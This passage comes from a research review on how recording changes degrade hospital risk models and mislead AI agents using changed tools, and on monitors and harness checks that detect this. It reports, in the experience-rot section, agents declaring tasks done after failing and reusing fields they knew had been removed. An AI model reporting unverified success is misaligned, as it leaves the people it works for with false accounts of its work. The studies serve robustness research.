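The fixed cut-offs for the index also ignore the number of patients. When nothing has changed, the index for an input with $k$ groups still averages about $(k-1)/m$ in a sample of $m$ patients. With ten groups and 100 patients, that average is 0.09, and the index would pass 0.1 about a third of the time. With 10,000 patients, the average is only 0.0009, so an index of 0.08 is overwhelming evidence of a change, but staff following the rule would ignore it. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) also criticises the rule for calling for a new model too often in small samples and not often enough in large ones,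 and proposes cut-offs that depend on the sample size and the number of groups.

An ordinary significance test has the opposite problem, because with enough data it flags changes that hardly matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among a bank's customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers, this change is statistically significant (p = 0.15%).

If a group empties completely, the index becomes infinite because the formula takes the logarithm of zero. Monitoring software should treat this as an alarm instead of discarding it as a calculation error, since Boston's software change emptied groups this way.

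None of these measures can distinguish a change in people from a change in recording. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of risk. When a new lender looks up the whole population for marketing, everyone gains an enquiry, and some customers exceed the threshold without having become riskier. They set such cases aside on the grounds that these have no true effect on the model's accuracy, which is odd, since the scorecard would now overestimate these customers' risk.

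The pattern over time can help to distinguish recording changes from real ones. Sáez and colleagues estimate the distribution of codes in each month, measure how much every pair of months differs, and plot the months as points, with similar months close together. They applied this method to 512,000 deaths in the Spanish region of Valencia. The months of flu epidemics in 2002, 2005 and 2009 appeared as outliers. A new death certificate in 2009 separated all the later months from the earlier ones, even though the registry had retrospectively corrected the recorded causes of death. A lasting shift that starts on the date of an administrative change is good evidence of a recording change, but a new treatment guideline can also take effect on a fixed date.

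Recording errors that cancel out across patients leave an input's distribution unchanged. To find them, a hospital can compare two copies of the same patient's record, as Ötles and colleagues did with Michigan's live data feed and data warehouse. The hospital can't make this comparison until the warehouse is updated, which can take up to a week.

### Clusters before and after the ICD switch

Input checks are useful only if shifts in the inputs accompany changes in performance. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) looked for such a link in 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019 in the newer edition of MIMIC. The inputs were patient characteristics such as age and sex, plus diagnosis and procedure codes, which the team had merged into broad chapters shared by ICD-9 and ICD-10.

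Without using outcomes, the team compressed the inputs to three dimensions, estimated their distribution in each year, and grouped similar years. This produced two clusters, 2008–2014 and 2015–2019. The team also trained models on each year's patients to predict death in hospital and tested every model on all 12 years. Grouping the years by the share of deaths that the random forests correctly predicted also gave two clusters, 2008–2013 and 2014–2019.

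Models predicted death best in patients whose records used the same ICD version as the training data. Although the team had translated the codes into common chapters, the relation between the recorded inputs and death had probably changed. If patients had only become harder to predict, models trained on recent years would also have done badly on recent patients.

The statistical evidence for the link is weaker than it looks. A test of whether the two sets of clusters matched gave p-values of 0.02 or 0.03 in 23 of 24 comparisons, but it assumes that the 12 years could cluster in any combination. Neighbouring years tend to resemble each other, so almost any gradual trend will split into an early block and a late one. If each set of years split at a random point, the two splits would fall within a year of each other about a quarter of the time (31 of 121 combinations).

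The dates are also uncertain. MIMIC gives only a three-year range for each patient, so the year Fernández-Narro and colleagues assigned can be off by one. They acknowledge that this may have made the break look sharper, but they reached the same conclusions using the three-year groups.

Such an association can show that the records and the models' performance changed at about the same time, but not that the new codes caused the change in performance, because other things at the hospital changed too, including how often staff took microbiology samples. The title calls the method an early indicator, but the clusters come from an analysis of all 12 years at once. A hospital in November 2015 would have had one month of new data to compare with the past.

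### Alert rates

Counting alerts requires only the model's scores. The program calculates the share of patients flagged each day and compares it with the usual share, allowing for chance variation. This takes a day, and the result matters directly to staff because each alert creates work for them.

The counts from the 24 hospitals in spring 2020 give an idea of how fast such a monitor could be. Before the pandemic, 9.4% of patients had an alert. Two weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the average hospital in the group had about 286 patients, for whom the standard error of that share is

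$$\sqrt{\frac{0.094 \times 0.906}{286}} \approx 1.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

If patients are treated as independent, which is a simplification, an alarm set at three standard errors above normal would sound at 14.6%. The actual share that week was 15.2%, so an average hospital would have had a warning at least a week before Michigan paused its alerts. But at that point the departure of healthier patients could have explained nearly all of the rise, so the alarm would have been a reason to investigate, not proof that the model had failed.

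An alert count can't reveal recording changes in a score that always flags a fixed percentage of patients, such as the one at the Veterans Health Administration. For those scores, a monitor should track the estimated risks before the program converts them to percentiles. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that even the average risk can stay level when two inputs shift in opposite directions.

### Calibration and accuracy

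Once outcomes are known, a hospital can compare them with the predictions. The delay is the prediction period plus the time the records take to become complete. For the veterans' score, the delay is at least 90 days.

Detection takes even longer when there are few outcomes to count. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100 customers with an average default risk of 5% over a year. A correct model would predict five defaults, but by chance the actual number could easily be anywhere from one to nine. The Boston intensive care study had about 135 deaths a year. The standard deviation of such a count is about 12, so even after a full year, only an error of roughly 17% (two standard deviations) or more in the predicted number of deaths would stand out.

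Calibration usually deteriorates before ranking does. *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) found 15 studies that had tried to repair a clinical model after dataset shift. Calibration got worse in all 11 studies that measured it, but ranking got worse in only three of 12, and those three all used data from Beth Israel Deaconess. These proportions probably overstate how often models fail, because researchers are more likely to attempt a repair when something is wrong.

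Checking predictions against outcomes can also mislead. A change in the definition of sepsis can make a sound model appear to fail or hide a real failure. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents a death, the alert looks like a false alarm. An average over all patients can hide large errors for the few whose records changed.

### Alarms without harm, and harm without alarms

The most detailed account of false alarms comes from Meta. Its engineers used to receive an alert whenever the share of filled-in values for an input dropped by more than 30%. According to Shankar and colleagues, the alerts produced so many false positives that engineers silenced them. Some found that adjusting the threshold by hand helped, but it took too much effort, and they eventually abandoned the method.

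Many of these alarms were false because a model's accuracy usually stays the same when an unimportant input breaks. Testing more inputs also produces more false alarms. A test at the 5% level on each of Michigan's 8,070 inputs would flag about 400 of them even if nothing had changed.

Meta's replacement groups related inputs and compares each day with many individual earlier days, so that an ordinary weekend doesn't trigger an alert. The team counted an alert as correct only if a model retrained on that day's data performed worse. On Instagram data, the share of alerts that were correct was on average 2.1 times as high as with an earlier method. According to the conference version of the study, *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2023), the main comparison used a setting that caught 90% of failures.

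A baseline that moves with the data can reduce false alarms, but it is risky for a fixed model. If a monitor compares each day with the previous seven, then within a week of a permanent recording change, the baseline contains only data recorded the new way. The alarm stops, although the model is still wrong. A monitor for a fixed model should therefore keep the training data as its baseline, perhaps alongside a recent one.

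In medicine, 19 inputs to the veterans' score shifted markedly by 2020 while its AUROC stayed stable, and removing the suspect inputs did not reduce the decline in its other measures. An alarm about changes in the same records can also be justified for one model but not for another. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, trained neural networks on MIMIC patients from 2008–2010 to make four predictions four hours after admission to intensive care. By 2017–2019, the AUROC for sepsis had dropped by 0.090, but predictions of death and of the need for a ventilator had worsened much less.

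This seems to conflict with Fernández-Narro and colleagues, who found that models predicting death in the same database were sensitive to the ICD switch. Different inputs may explain the conflict. Their models used only patient characteristics and codes, while the 2022 study also used laboratory results, prescriptions and bedside measurements, which could make up for a changed code. If so, a shift in diagnosis codes is a serious warning only for models that depend heavily on those codes.

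For a logistic regression, a monitor can estimate how much a recording change shifts the predictions by multiplying the change in each input's average by the input's weight. For example, if a code doubles the odds, its weight is 0.69, so a rise from 10% to 20% of records raises the average log-odds by 0.069. If the weight were 0.01, the same rise would have almost no effect. Shankar and colleagues rejected importance weights at Meta because its models are retrained often and many have no clear weights, but a fixed hospital score is not retrained and its weights are known.

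Harm that triggers no alarm is harder to document, because somebody has to discover it in another way. It could happen with a change like the one in the heart attack category, which more than doubled while the index would have stayed near zero. In the constructed example where coders swap equal numbers of patients into and out of a code, no check on that input or the model's output could raise an alarm.

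### Choosing a repair

If a change only relabels or rescales an input, remapping can correct it without altering the model or waiting for outcomes. For new item numbers, staff need a table that links each old number to its replacement. If a new monitor reads $x' = a + bx$ when the old one reads $x$, they can measure some patients with both devices, estimate $a$ and $b$, and give the model $(x'-a)/b$. Remapping cannot restore lost detail, such as which of seven tuberculosis codes applied once all seven have been merged into one. In their 2021 review, Guo and colleagues found just two studies of a changed record system, both about Boston's software change.

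Recalibration fits a change that leaves patients in roughly the right order but makes their risks too high, too low or too extreme. It adjusts the model's output:

$$\text{log-odds}_{\text{new}} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{log-odds}_{\text{old}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ corrects predicted risks that are consistently too high or too low, for example because a new device adds the same amount to every reading. The slope $\beta$ corrects predicted risks that are too extreme, as when measurements become noisier, or too moderate, as when they become more precise.

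Recalibration with a positive slope keeps patients in the same order, so it does not change the AUROC or which veterans are in the top tenth. This explains why recalibration always improved calibration in the 2021 review but often did not improve ranking. If only half the wards have new monitors, a single correction for the whole hospital will be wrong in both halves.

Retraining is suitable when an input's meaning has changed and nobody can convert the new values back to the old ones, as with the more sensitive troponin test and the regrouped diabetes codes. The hospital first needs enough patients with both new-style records and known outcomes. In five of the studies in the 2021 review, retraining improved calibration, but often no more than recalibration, which needs less data. One procedure in the review tests several updates, including no update, and picks the simplest one that performs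 as well as the more complex ones. It recommended more complex updates when calibration had deteriorated more and when more new data were available.

How far back the training data should go depends on the change. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, simulated yearly retraining on American cancer registry data from 1975 to 2013. The registry introduced a set of fields for the extent of disease in 1983, replaced it with a second set in 1988, and removed the second set in 2003. When the second set was introduced, the AUROC for predicting five-year survival in lung cancer jumped. Models trained only on the latest four years came to rely on those fields and got much worse when the registry removed them. Models trained after 1988 on all past data avoided that drop, probably because their training data also included patients without the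 fields.

In Boston, by contrast, most models trained on all past data adapted slowly, probably because Boston's new item numbers had never appeared before, whereas the cancer registry returned to a kind of record already in its history. Old data help if the new format resembles a past one; otherwise they help only after someone has translated them. Zhou, Chen and Lipton also found that a short window worked better for national COVID-19 data, which had many patients, few inputs and rapid change.

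Retraining a model during a temporary fault can make it wrong after the fault is fixed. Shankar and colleagues describe an app release that breaks the audio, which corrupts every input related to sound. A model retrained that day learns from the corrupted inputs and becomes wrong again once engineers fix the audio. The usual test before release may not catch this, because the test data come from the same day. A hospital should therefore find out whether a change is permanent before it retrains.

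Dropping an input is suitable when a field has disappeared for good or changes too often to be reliable. The other inputs must contain most of the same information, and staff must refit the model, because keeping the old weights can cause most of the damage. In the imitation of Epic's sepsis network, leaving out the diagnosis codes reduced performance only slightly and prevented most of the later decline. Banks sometimes exclude such inputs in advance, and Du Pisanie and colleagues advise developers to leave out any attribute that may not be available in future.

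Pausing the model is appropriate after a sudden change with an unknown cause, or after a known change when no repair is ready. Finlayson and colleagues list temporary deactivation as one possible response to unexpected events, depending on the cause. Pausing stops wrong predictions immediately, but patients also lose any benefit from correct ones, so wards need another way to identify those at risk. Returning to an earlier version of the model, a standard response at Meta, helps if retraining caused the fault. It won't fix a problem caused by changed inputs, because the earlier version receives them too.

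### Training models to withstand change

A hospital would need fewer repairs if it could train a model in advance to withstand changes. In a 2022 study, Guo and colleagues tested two families of methods intended to do this. Domain generalization methods train a model on data from several periods, mostly to find patterns that hold in all of them. Domain adaptation methods also use records from the new period, without their outcomes, so that the network represents old and new patients similarly.

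The team trained these models on patients from 2008 to 2016 and tested them on patients from 2017 to 2019. For adaptation, the team also used up to 1,500 unlabelled records from the later period. For comparison, it trained ordinary networks on the same years. The table shows the sepsis results per 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, when the model flags everyone whose predicted risk is above 10%.

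| Training data and method | Test period | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010, ordinary | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010, ordinary | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016, ordinary | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, adaptation | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019, ordinary | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Adaptation produced one fewer false alarm than ordinary training on the same years. Across all tasks and methods, some of the specially trained models did significantly better than ordinary ones and others significantly worse, but the paper describes all the differences as relatively small, with AUROC differences ranging from −0.003 to 0.050. It concludes that the methods did not produce more robust models. Plain retraining on more recent data raised the AUROC by up to 0.049.

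Guo and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard it is to build a robust model without knowing what kind of shift to expect. When the shift is a recording change, the hospital often knows what to expect. For example, it may have a table that lists items 211 and 220045 as both meaning heart rate, which these methods would otherwise have to infer from patterns in the data.

The study suggested pretrained foundation models as a promising alternative. Later work on health-record models, described above, supports this for dataset shift in general. Pretraining may help a model cope when familiar codes become more or less common, but it cannot help with a code that is missing from the model's fixed list.

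### Which monitor would have caught which case

The table matches the earlier hospital cases with the checks most likely to have caught them. The entries are judgements made in hindsight from the published figures. The table includes the veterans' score and the 2020 alert surge, although recording changes may have had little to do with either.

| Case | First check likely to fire | What it would have found | Check likely to miss it |
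|---|---|---|---|
| New record software in Boston, 2008 | Notice, then a daily count of patients with each input | Old item numbers empty | Range checks on single values |
| Live feed for Michigan's infection model | Patient-by-patient comparison with the warehouse, up to a week later | A fifth of inputs differing on more than 1% of patient-days | Schema checks |
| Sepsis network that had never seen ICD-10 codes | Notice, then a list of allowed codes | Unknown codes on the first day | Counts of broad disease chapters |
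| Heart attack category after the ICD switch | Relative change in each category, within months | A rise of 131.5% | Population stability index |
| Vasopressor doses in the wrong units | Range check | Doses above 3 | The same check, for smaller wrong entries |
| Sepsis coding guidance in California, 2003 | Notice, then monthly code counts | A jump of 4.0 severe cases per 1,000 admissions | Schema checks |
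| AI scribes in Massachusetts primary care | Notice, then a comparison of notes with and without a scribe | Longer notes but fewer depression codes | Schema checks |
| Cancer mortality model, 2020 | Alert rate | Fewer patients flagged as high-risk | Overall AUROC and calibration |
| Epic sepsis alerts, spring 2020 | Alert rate, about two weeks after the first COVID-19 case | Share of patients flagged up from 9% to 15% | Notices |
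| Veterans' risk score, 2019–2020 | Calibration, after at least 90 days | Fewer outcomes than predicted | Number of patients flagged |

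## How changed tools and data formats mislead AI agents

A hospital risk score reads a fixed list of fields, so when one is renamed, the score receives a blank. An AI agent works mostly from text, including descriptions of its tools, so it can often infer what a renamed field is for. But it can also misread a value whose meaning has changed, and then act on that misreading.

### What an agent reads

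When someone asks an agent to schedule a meeting, the language model receives the request along with definitions of the available tools. In Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting agents to outside services, a definition includes the tool's name, a plain-language description, and a schema listing the parameters and their types. The model chooses a tool and writes a call, the service carries it out, and the result returns to the model as text.

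The model may also read documentation, the earlier conversation and notes it saved in past sessions. Some agents also have skills, which Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) define in *SoK* as reusable procedures with conditions for starting and stopping. A skill can be a page of instructions or a piece of code.

Any of these inputs can become misleading while the model stays fixed.

| Input | Example | What can go wrong |
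|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Calendar and mail tools | The provider adds a second tool that looks similar |
| Tool description | "Creates an event", with a sample call | The sample still uses an old field name |
| Parameter schema | `attendees`, a list of addresses | The field becomes `guests` |
| Returned value | `priority: 1` | 1 meant the highest priority and now means the lowest |
| Documentation | "Priority is an integer from 1 to 4" | It leaves out which end is highest |
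| Memory and skills | "Put participants in `attendees`" | The service changes and the note does not |

The Model Context Protocol allows a tool list to change, and a service can send a notice when it does, but the notice doesn't correct an agent's old notes. A survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), calls version tracking for such notes essential but rarely implemented. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), the protocol's registry of servers (the programs that offer tools) does not version tool definitions, so it doesn't show when a tool's behavior has changed. Even in the fields that the registry does version, 40.6% of servers with several versions had changed meaning or destination under the same identifier.

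### Renamed fields

Suppose a calendar service renames `attendees` to `guests`. If the service rejects unknown fields, an agent that sends the old name gets an error and can look up the new name and try again. Errors are common in practice. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed remote servers for 12 weeks and found that the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%, largely because of bad-request and internal server errors.

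An agent that reads the new definition first will use `guests` and never see an error. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this with six language models and a small calendar service. Agents new to the service succeeded in 99% of tasks with the renamed field.

Renaming a field is dangerous when the service ignores undeclared fields. Xu and colleagues cite *SilentProbe* (2026), a study in which four of five production endpoints accepted an undeclared parameter without returning an error. If an agent sends attendees under the old name, `attendees`, such a service reports success but stores a meeting with no participants.

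### A field whose meaning has changed

The hardest case is a field that keeps its name, type and range but changes its meaning. Todoist, a to-do list service, has a priority field that runs from 1 to 4. Xu and colleagues found that the highest priority is 1 in some parts of its documentation and connecting software, but 4 in others.

In a made-up example, an IT department uses a task service in which 1 is the highest priority. Each morning, an agent messages the on-call engineer about the highest-priority tasks and postpones the lowest-priority ones by a week. The agent has a saved note that 1 means highest. The service then reverses the scale and changes every stored task's priority from $x$ to $5 - x$.

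| Task | Value before | Agent's action | Value after | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server outage | 1 | Messages the engineer | 4 | Postpones it by a week |
| New office chairs | 4 | Postpones it by a week | 1 | Messages the engineer |

The field still contains whole numbers from 1 to 4, so a schema check passes. If the department has as many tasks at priority 1 as at 4, and as many at 2 as at 3, the distribution of values also stays the same, and comparing this week's inputs with last week's doesn't reveal the change. No information is lost, since subtracting each value from 5 restores the old scale, but somebody has to know about the change to do this.

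The agent also writes to the service. When asked to give a security update the highest priority, it sends a 1, which the service now stores as the lowest. A careful agent might read the task back to check, but a returned 1 would look correct. The check reveals the mistake only if the service returns a word such as "Low".

Incomplete documentation can also distort a request. In one test for *SilentProbe*, the documentation for a car search listed only "used or new" as conditions, although the service also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When people asked for certified cars, the models searched for used ones in all 23 cases, and each search returned 21 plausible results of the wrong kind.

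### When experience makes an agent fail

Xu and colleagues measured how an agent's past success affects its response to a silent change. Two groups of agents first completed a task, such as setting a priority, and then received a similar one. For one group the service stayed the same, and for the other the team switched it to a version that differed in one detail. A third group had no earlier task. The service accepted outdated calls and gave the same response as it did to correct ones.

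| What the agent could find out | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| New field or values appear in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| New field or values appear only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Documentation explains the new meaning of a number | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Documentation gives the number's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |

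The percentages are shares of tasks completed correctly. The last row covers the reversed priority scale and three similar changes, to weekday numbering, month numbering and the unit of a duration. Agents without experience had to guess in these cases, and they did well when the service matched their usual assumption. They always succeeded when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0. Agents with outdated experience used the old meaning in every first attempt.

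Experienced agents mostly failed because they stopped checking. At most 6% of them searched the documentation before making a change, whether or not their experience was still valid. Some reused an old field even though they could see the new definition. In one run, the model GLM-5.3-Flash wrote in its reasoning that `duration_minutes` was no longer in the schema, then continued, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." When the documentation was complete, 347 of the 348 failed runs ended with a message that the task was done.

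Saving the experience outside the conversation reduced the problem but did not remove it. On tasks that needed information from the earlier session, agents with outdated experience succeeded 47% of the time with the full conversation, 72% with a memory file and 61% with a skill. Agents with valid experience succeeded between 91% and 100% of the time. With outdated experience, success fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

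Telling the agent that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction next to the request, telling the agent to read the documentation first, raised it to 99%, but success stayed at 25% when the documentation did not explain the numbers. Telling the agent to read back the result raised success to 91% when the documentation explained the numbers and 69% when it did not. The 69% depends on the test services displaying stored values in words such as "Highest". I expect reading back to help much less with a service that returns only the number.

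### The interface-drift study

In October 2026, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested changes that alter a tool's wording but not what it does. They made three kinds of change:

- They added stale examples with old field names to the tool descriptions.
- They renamed parameters in the schemas.
- They added distractor tools, whose descriptions overlapped with that of the right tool.

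The main model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. It attempted 300 tasks from DICE-Bench, in which the details of a request are scattered through a conversation among several people. It also attempted 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests single calls to many different services. The BFCL changes were more severe, with three distractors per task instead of one.

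The team also applied each change separately to the DICE tasks.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale examples | 76.0% | 74.7% | 81.3% |
| Renamed parameters | 76.7% | 76.0% | 83.0% |
| Distractor tool | 75.7% | 71.0% | 81.7% |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% | 81.3% |

Renaming parameters lowered the score by 0.7 points, which is less than the difference between runs on the unchanged tools. Nearly all of the drop came from adding the distractor tool. Each DICE task had originally offered only one tool, so the model had never had to choose between tools.

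The repair happens while the agent is running. A program called a validator checks each call against the current schema for a valid tool name, the required fields and the right structure. If a call fails this check, the model receives a list of the errors and tries again. If the call names no tool, the model first has to pick one. In the main runs, this raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on DICE and from 58.0% to 80.5% on BFCL. Asking the model again without the list of errors raised accuracy by no more than two points. Some of the improvement came from fixing mistakes the model also made with the original tools, which is why the repaired scores in the table are higher than the scores before the change.

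The changes caused the model to fail 22 tasks on DICE and 45 on BFCL that it had solved before. The validator flagged 20 of the DICE failures and all of the BFCL failures. The repair then fixed 19 of the flagged failures on DICE and 33 on BFCL.

This result doesn't extend to a field whose meaning has changed, because every change in the study preserved meaning. After the reversal, `priority: 1` would still pass validation because it has the right field, the right type and an allowed value. Richer checks have a similar limit. The checker in *Outcome Monitors* (2026) caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule for structured values, but only 6 of 27 faults inside plausible text.

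The changes were also the team's own inventions. To see how realistic these changes were, Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared them with 11 entries in the change logs of Notion and Stripe, two companies whose services many programs use. Six entries matched directly, three were close, and two were larger redesigns outside the study's scope.

### Errors and plausible wrong values

An agent may notice when it receives a wrong value. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested how often this happens by inserting faults into 24 multi-step BFCL tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. Six models completed 1,920 trials. In each faulty trial, one tool call timed out, failed because the tool was unavailable, rejected a parameter as if it had been renamed, or returned a wrong value of the right type. Wrong values included numbers off by 20% to 60% and lists with one item missing.

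Another language model, which was not told whether there was a fault, then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its verdicts matched Kraishan's in 86% of sampled cases.

| What the tool returned | Share of trials in which the agent flagged a problem |
|---|---|
| Timeout error | 91.6% |
| Missing-tool error | 91.2% |
| Renamed-parameter error | 91.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
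| Correct value | 26.8% |

The last row matters for interpreting the 58.8%. If agents would have raised the same false alarms anyway, they really detected only about 44% of the wrong values:

$$\frac{0.588 - 0.268}{1 - 0.268} \approx 0.44$$

Even that is probably too optimistic for a changed convention. Some of Kraishan's faults, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold, contradicted other information. But when a service reverses its whole priority scale, the values remain consistent with one another.

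Agents did worse on *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test built from e-commerce workflows. In one example, a profile tool listed a user's interest as local sports until an update gave too much weight to one word in a football video. The tool then returned "blockchain". Ten models continued 167 partly completed tasks, each of which had three versions, one with a correct value, one with a plausible wrong value and one with an obvious failure. The models noticed 21–34% of the wrong values, under a stricter definition that also required them to act on the problem. Their success rates were 72–83% with correct values, 51–56% after obvious failures and 28–40% with plausible wrong values.

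In that test, an agent could recover by calling the tool again, because the second call returned the correct value. After a lasting change in a tool, the second call would return the same misleading value as the first. Misleading values also occur outside laboratory tests, since *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) measured silent failures in 15 real services.

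### Code repairs that were accepted but wrong

Sometimes the changed tool is a programming language or a database, and a language model has to rewrite a program to work with the new version. The rewritten program can run without errors and still give wrong results. In *Accepted but Wrong* (November 2026), Chen, Zhu and colleagues studied how often a pre-release check would pass such a program. Their 73 tasks covered updates to Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside a browser) and the database SQLite.

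Python's `sum()` function quietly became more accurate between versions 3.9 and 3.12. Using it to add 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999 in Python 3.9 and 1.0 in Python 3.12, so new totals may no longer match those stored in a ledger. A test that adds 1.50 and 2.25 doesn't detect the change, because both versions return 3.75.

For each task, the team wrote a set of code fragments that could be combined into repairs. They ran every possible repair on the new software and used hidden inputs to find which were correct. Then they applied two checks that a company might use before release. One ran the program on typical inputs, and the other added a single input, written from the release notes, that tested the documented change.

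The check with typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs, and adding the extra input reduced this to 6.5%. For quiet changes alone, the share fell from 57.1% to 8.0%. Both checks rejected only 1.0% of the correct repairs. The 41.0% depends on which wrong repairs the menu includes, so it is not a general failure rate. With a larger menu, the overall shares of wrong repairs accepted were 27.8% and 4.5%.

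In a further experiment, three models wrote whole programs themselves, with 208 attempts each.

| Model | Wrong programs among those that ran | Wrong programs accepted, typical inputs | Wrong programs accepted, extra input added |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 of 137 | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 65 of 174 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 of 199 | 71.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model, made the fewest mistakes, but they were the hardest to catch. Its 23 wrong programs came from only nine groups of tasks, so the 48.1% figure is very uncertain.

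A model can also write the extra input. When GPT-5.6-luna wrote up to three inputs per task from the release notes, without seeing the program, the check accepted 7.0% of the wrong repairs on the original menu. But the model was bad at identifying which old results the new program still had to reproduce. When Chen and colleagues kept only the inputs it labeled as keeping their old result, the check accepted 15.7% of the wrong repairs, because the labels excluded many of the inputs that revealed the change.

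### Does general reasoning make agents sturdier?

None of these studies gave an agent and a fixed-input model the same changed records, so the two can only be compared indirectly. The evidence suggests that agents handle new names and layouts better, since they can read definitions they have never seen. More capable models also seem to cope better. In the interface-drift study, the changes to BFCL lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a stronger commercial model, only from 86.5% to 84.0%.

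Training affects how well an agent adapts to changed tools. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), a model fine-tuned on examples tended to keep calling old tools, while one trained by reinforcement learning sometimes switched to the new ones. But in two of the published examples, both models called a familiar tool even though, according to its new description, it returned only a constant for testing connections.

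Stronger models have a smaller advantage when a value is wrong. The two closed models that Zhang and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, kept an average of 52% of their normal success rate in these cases, compared with 39% for the open models. Newer models may do better.

Extra reasoning before each answer did not help agents notice faults. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models flagged faults 9.3 percentage points less often, changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often, and recovered about equally often. The difference in noticing was clearest in the Qwen family. Three pairs are too few to generalize from. Adding an instruction to check every result made no detectable difference in the one pair tested with it.

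Checking the result of a call seems to matter more than reasoning well beforehand. In the tests by Xu and colleagues with complete documentation and up-to-date tool definitions, Qwen3.8-Flash read back every change it made and succeeded in all its tasks despite outdated experience. MiniMax-M3 never read anything back and succeeded in 5% of its tasks, compared with 92% without experience. Across all six models, 94 of the 97 runs that made an outdated call and then read back the result succeeded. Of the 184 runs that made such a call and did not read back the result, 183 failed.

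## Monitoring AI agents for changed inputs

Agents with outdated experience seldom check whether a tool has changed. The harness, the ordinary program that runs an agent's tool calls and returns the results, can check instead. It can test a result before passing it to the language model, and it applies the same rule every time.

### Silent failures in 15 public services

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (November 2026) tested how 15 public research services, such as gene databases and paper archives, handled slightly wrong searches sent through their APIs, the interfaces programs use to send queries. Ten services ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count without a warning. ChEMBL, a database of molecules, returned 2,921,148 results instead of 4,225. Three services dropped a filter when its value contained a typo,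 such as a bad date. Of the 14 services tested for page size, six returned fewer records per page than requested. In total, 11 of the 15 services failed silently in at least one way.

The researchers introduced these mistakes themselves, but an agent that remembered the old name of a renamed filter would make the same one.

To see what agents do with such results, the team built a catalogue of 400 records and wrote 36 questions about it, such as how many samples came from tumours and passed quality control. The catalogue returned only a count, so agents could not inspect the records. The team then added six kinds of fault, including treating "and" as "or", dropping a filter, and capping the total at five. Seven open-weight models gave a wrong number in 74.0% of the runs with a fault.

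### One invariant in numbers

An invariant is a property that correct outputs must satisfy, so a violation proves that something is wrong. For example, the number of records that meet two conditions together cannot exceed the number that meet either one alone:

$$N(A \text{ and } B) \le N(A), \qquad N(A \text{ and } B) \le N(B)$$

A commercial people directory tested for *SilentProbe* gives real numbers for this.

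| Search | People found |
|---|---|
| Vice presidents at companies of any size | 160,884 |
| Vice presidents, company size written "51,200" | 28,417 |
| Vice presidents, company size written "51-200" | 160,884 |

The range must contain a comma. When it had a hyphen instead, the directory ignored the filter, so the count for both conditions equaled the count for vice presidents alone. Equal counts are suspicious but don't break the rule, since every vice president in a small directory might work at a company of that size. If the directory treated "and" as "or", the count could rise above 160,884, which would break the rule.

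SilentGuard, the harness software in the 15-service study, uses a stricter invariant that also counts the records that fail the second condition:

$$N(A \text{ and } B) + N(A \text{ and not } B) = N(A)$$

If the directory applies the size filter correctly and has a size recorded for every company, the two counts add up to the total: 28,417 + 132,467 = 160,884. If it ignores the filter in both searches, each count is 160,884 and the sum is 321,768, twice the total. SilentGuard repeats this test for each condition in a search, which takes two extra queries per condition but no extra call to a language model.

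The equation assumes that every record either meets a condition or fails it. A company of unknown size does neither, so the sum can be too low even when the directory works properly. This problem would arise constantly in hospital data because so many values are missing, so a hospital's harness would need a third query to count records with no value. Totals that change between queries can also cause false alarms.

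The invariant also cannot detect a change in what a field means. If a task service reverses its priority scale, the tasks with priority 1 and the tasks with other priorities still add up to all the tasks. The test shows whether the service applied the filter, but the agent may have requested the wrong priority.

### Warnings and withheld values

The researchers compared several ways of acting on a failed check. In the table, the remaining runs with a fault ended without a number, usually because the agent said it could not determine the count.

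| Response to a failed check | Wrong, with a fault | Correct, with a fault | Correct, no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 84.9% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 86.3% |
| Warning that names other tools to try | 37.2% | 9.8% | 82.5% |
| Warning, with permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard withholds the value | 1.7% | 2.4% | 84.9% |

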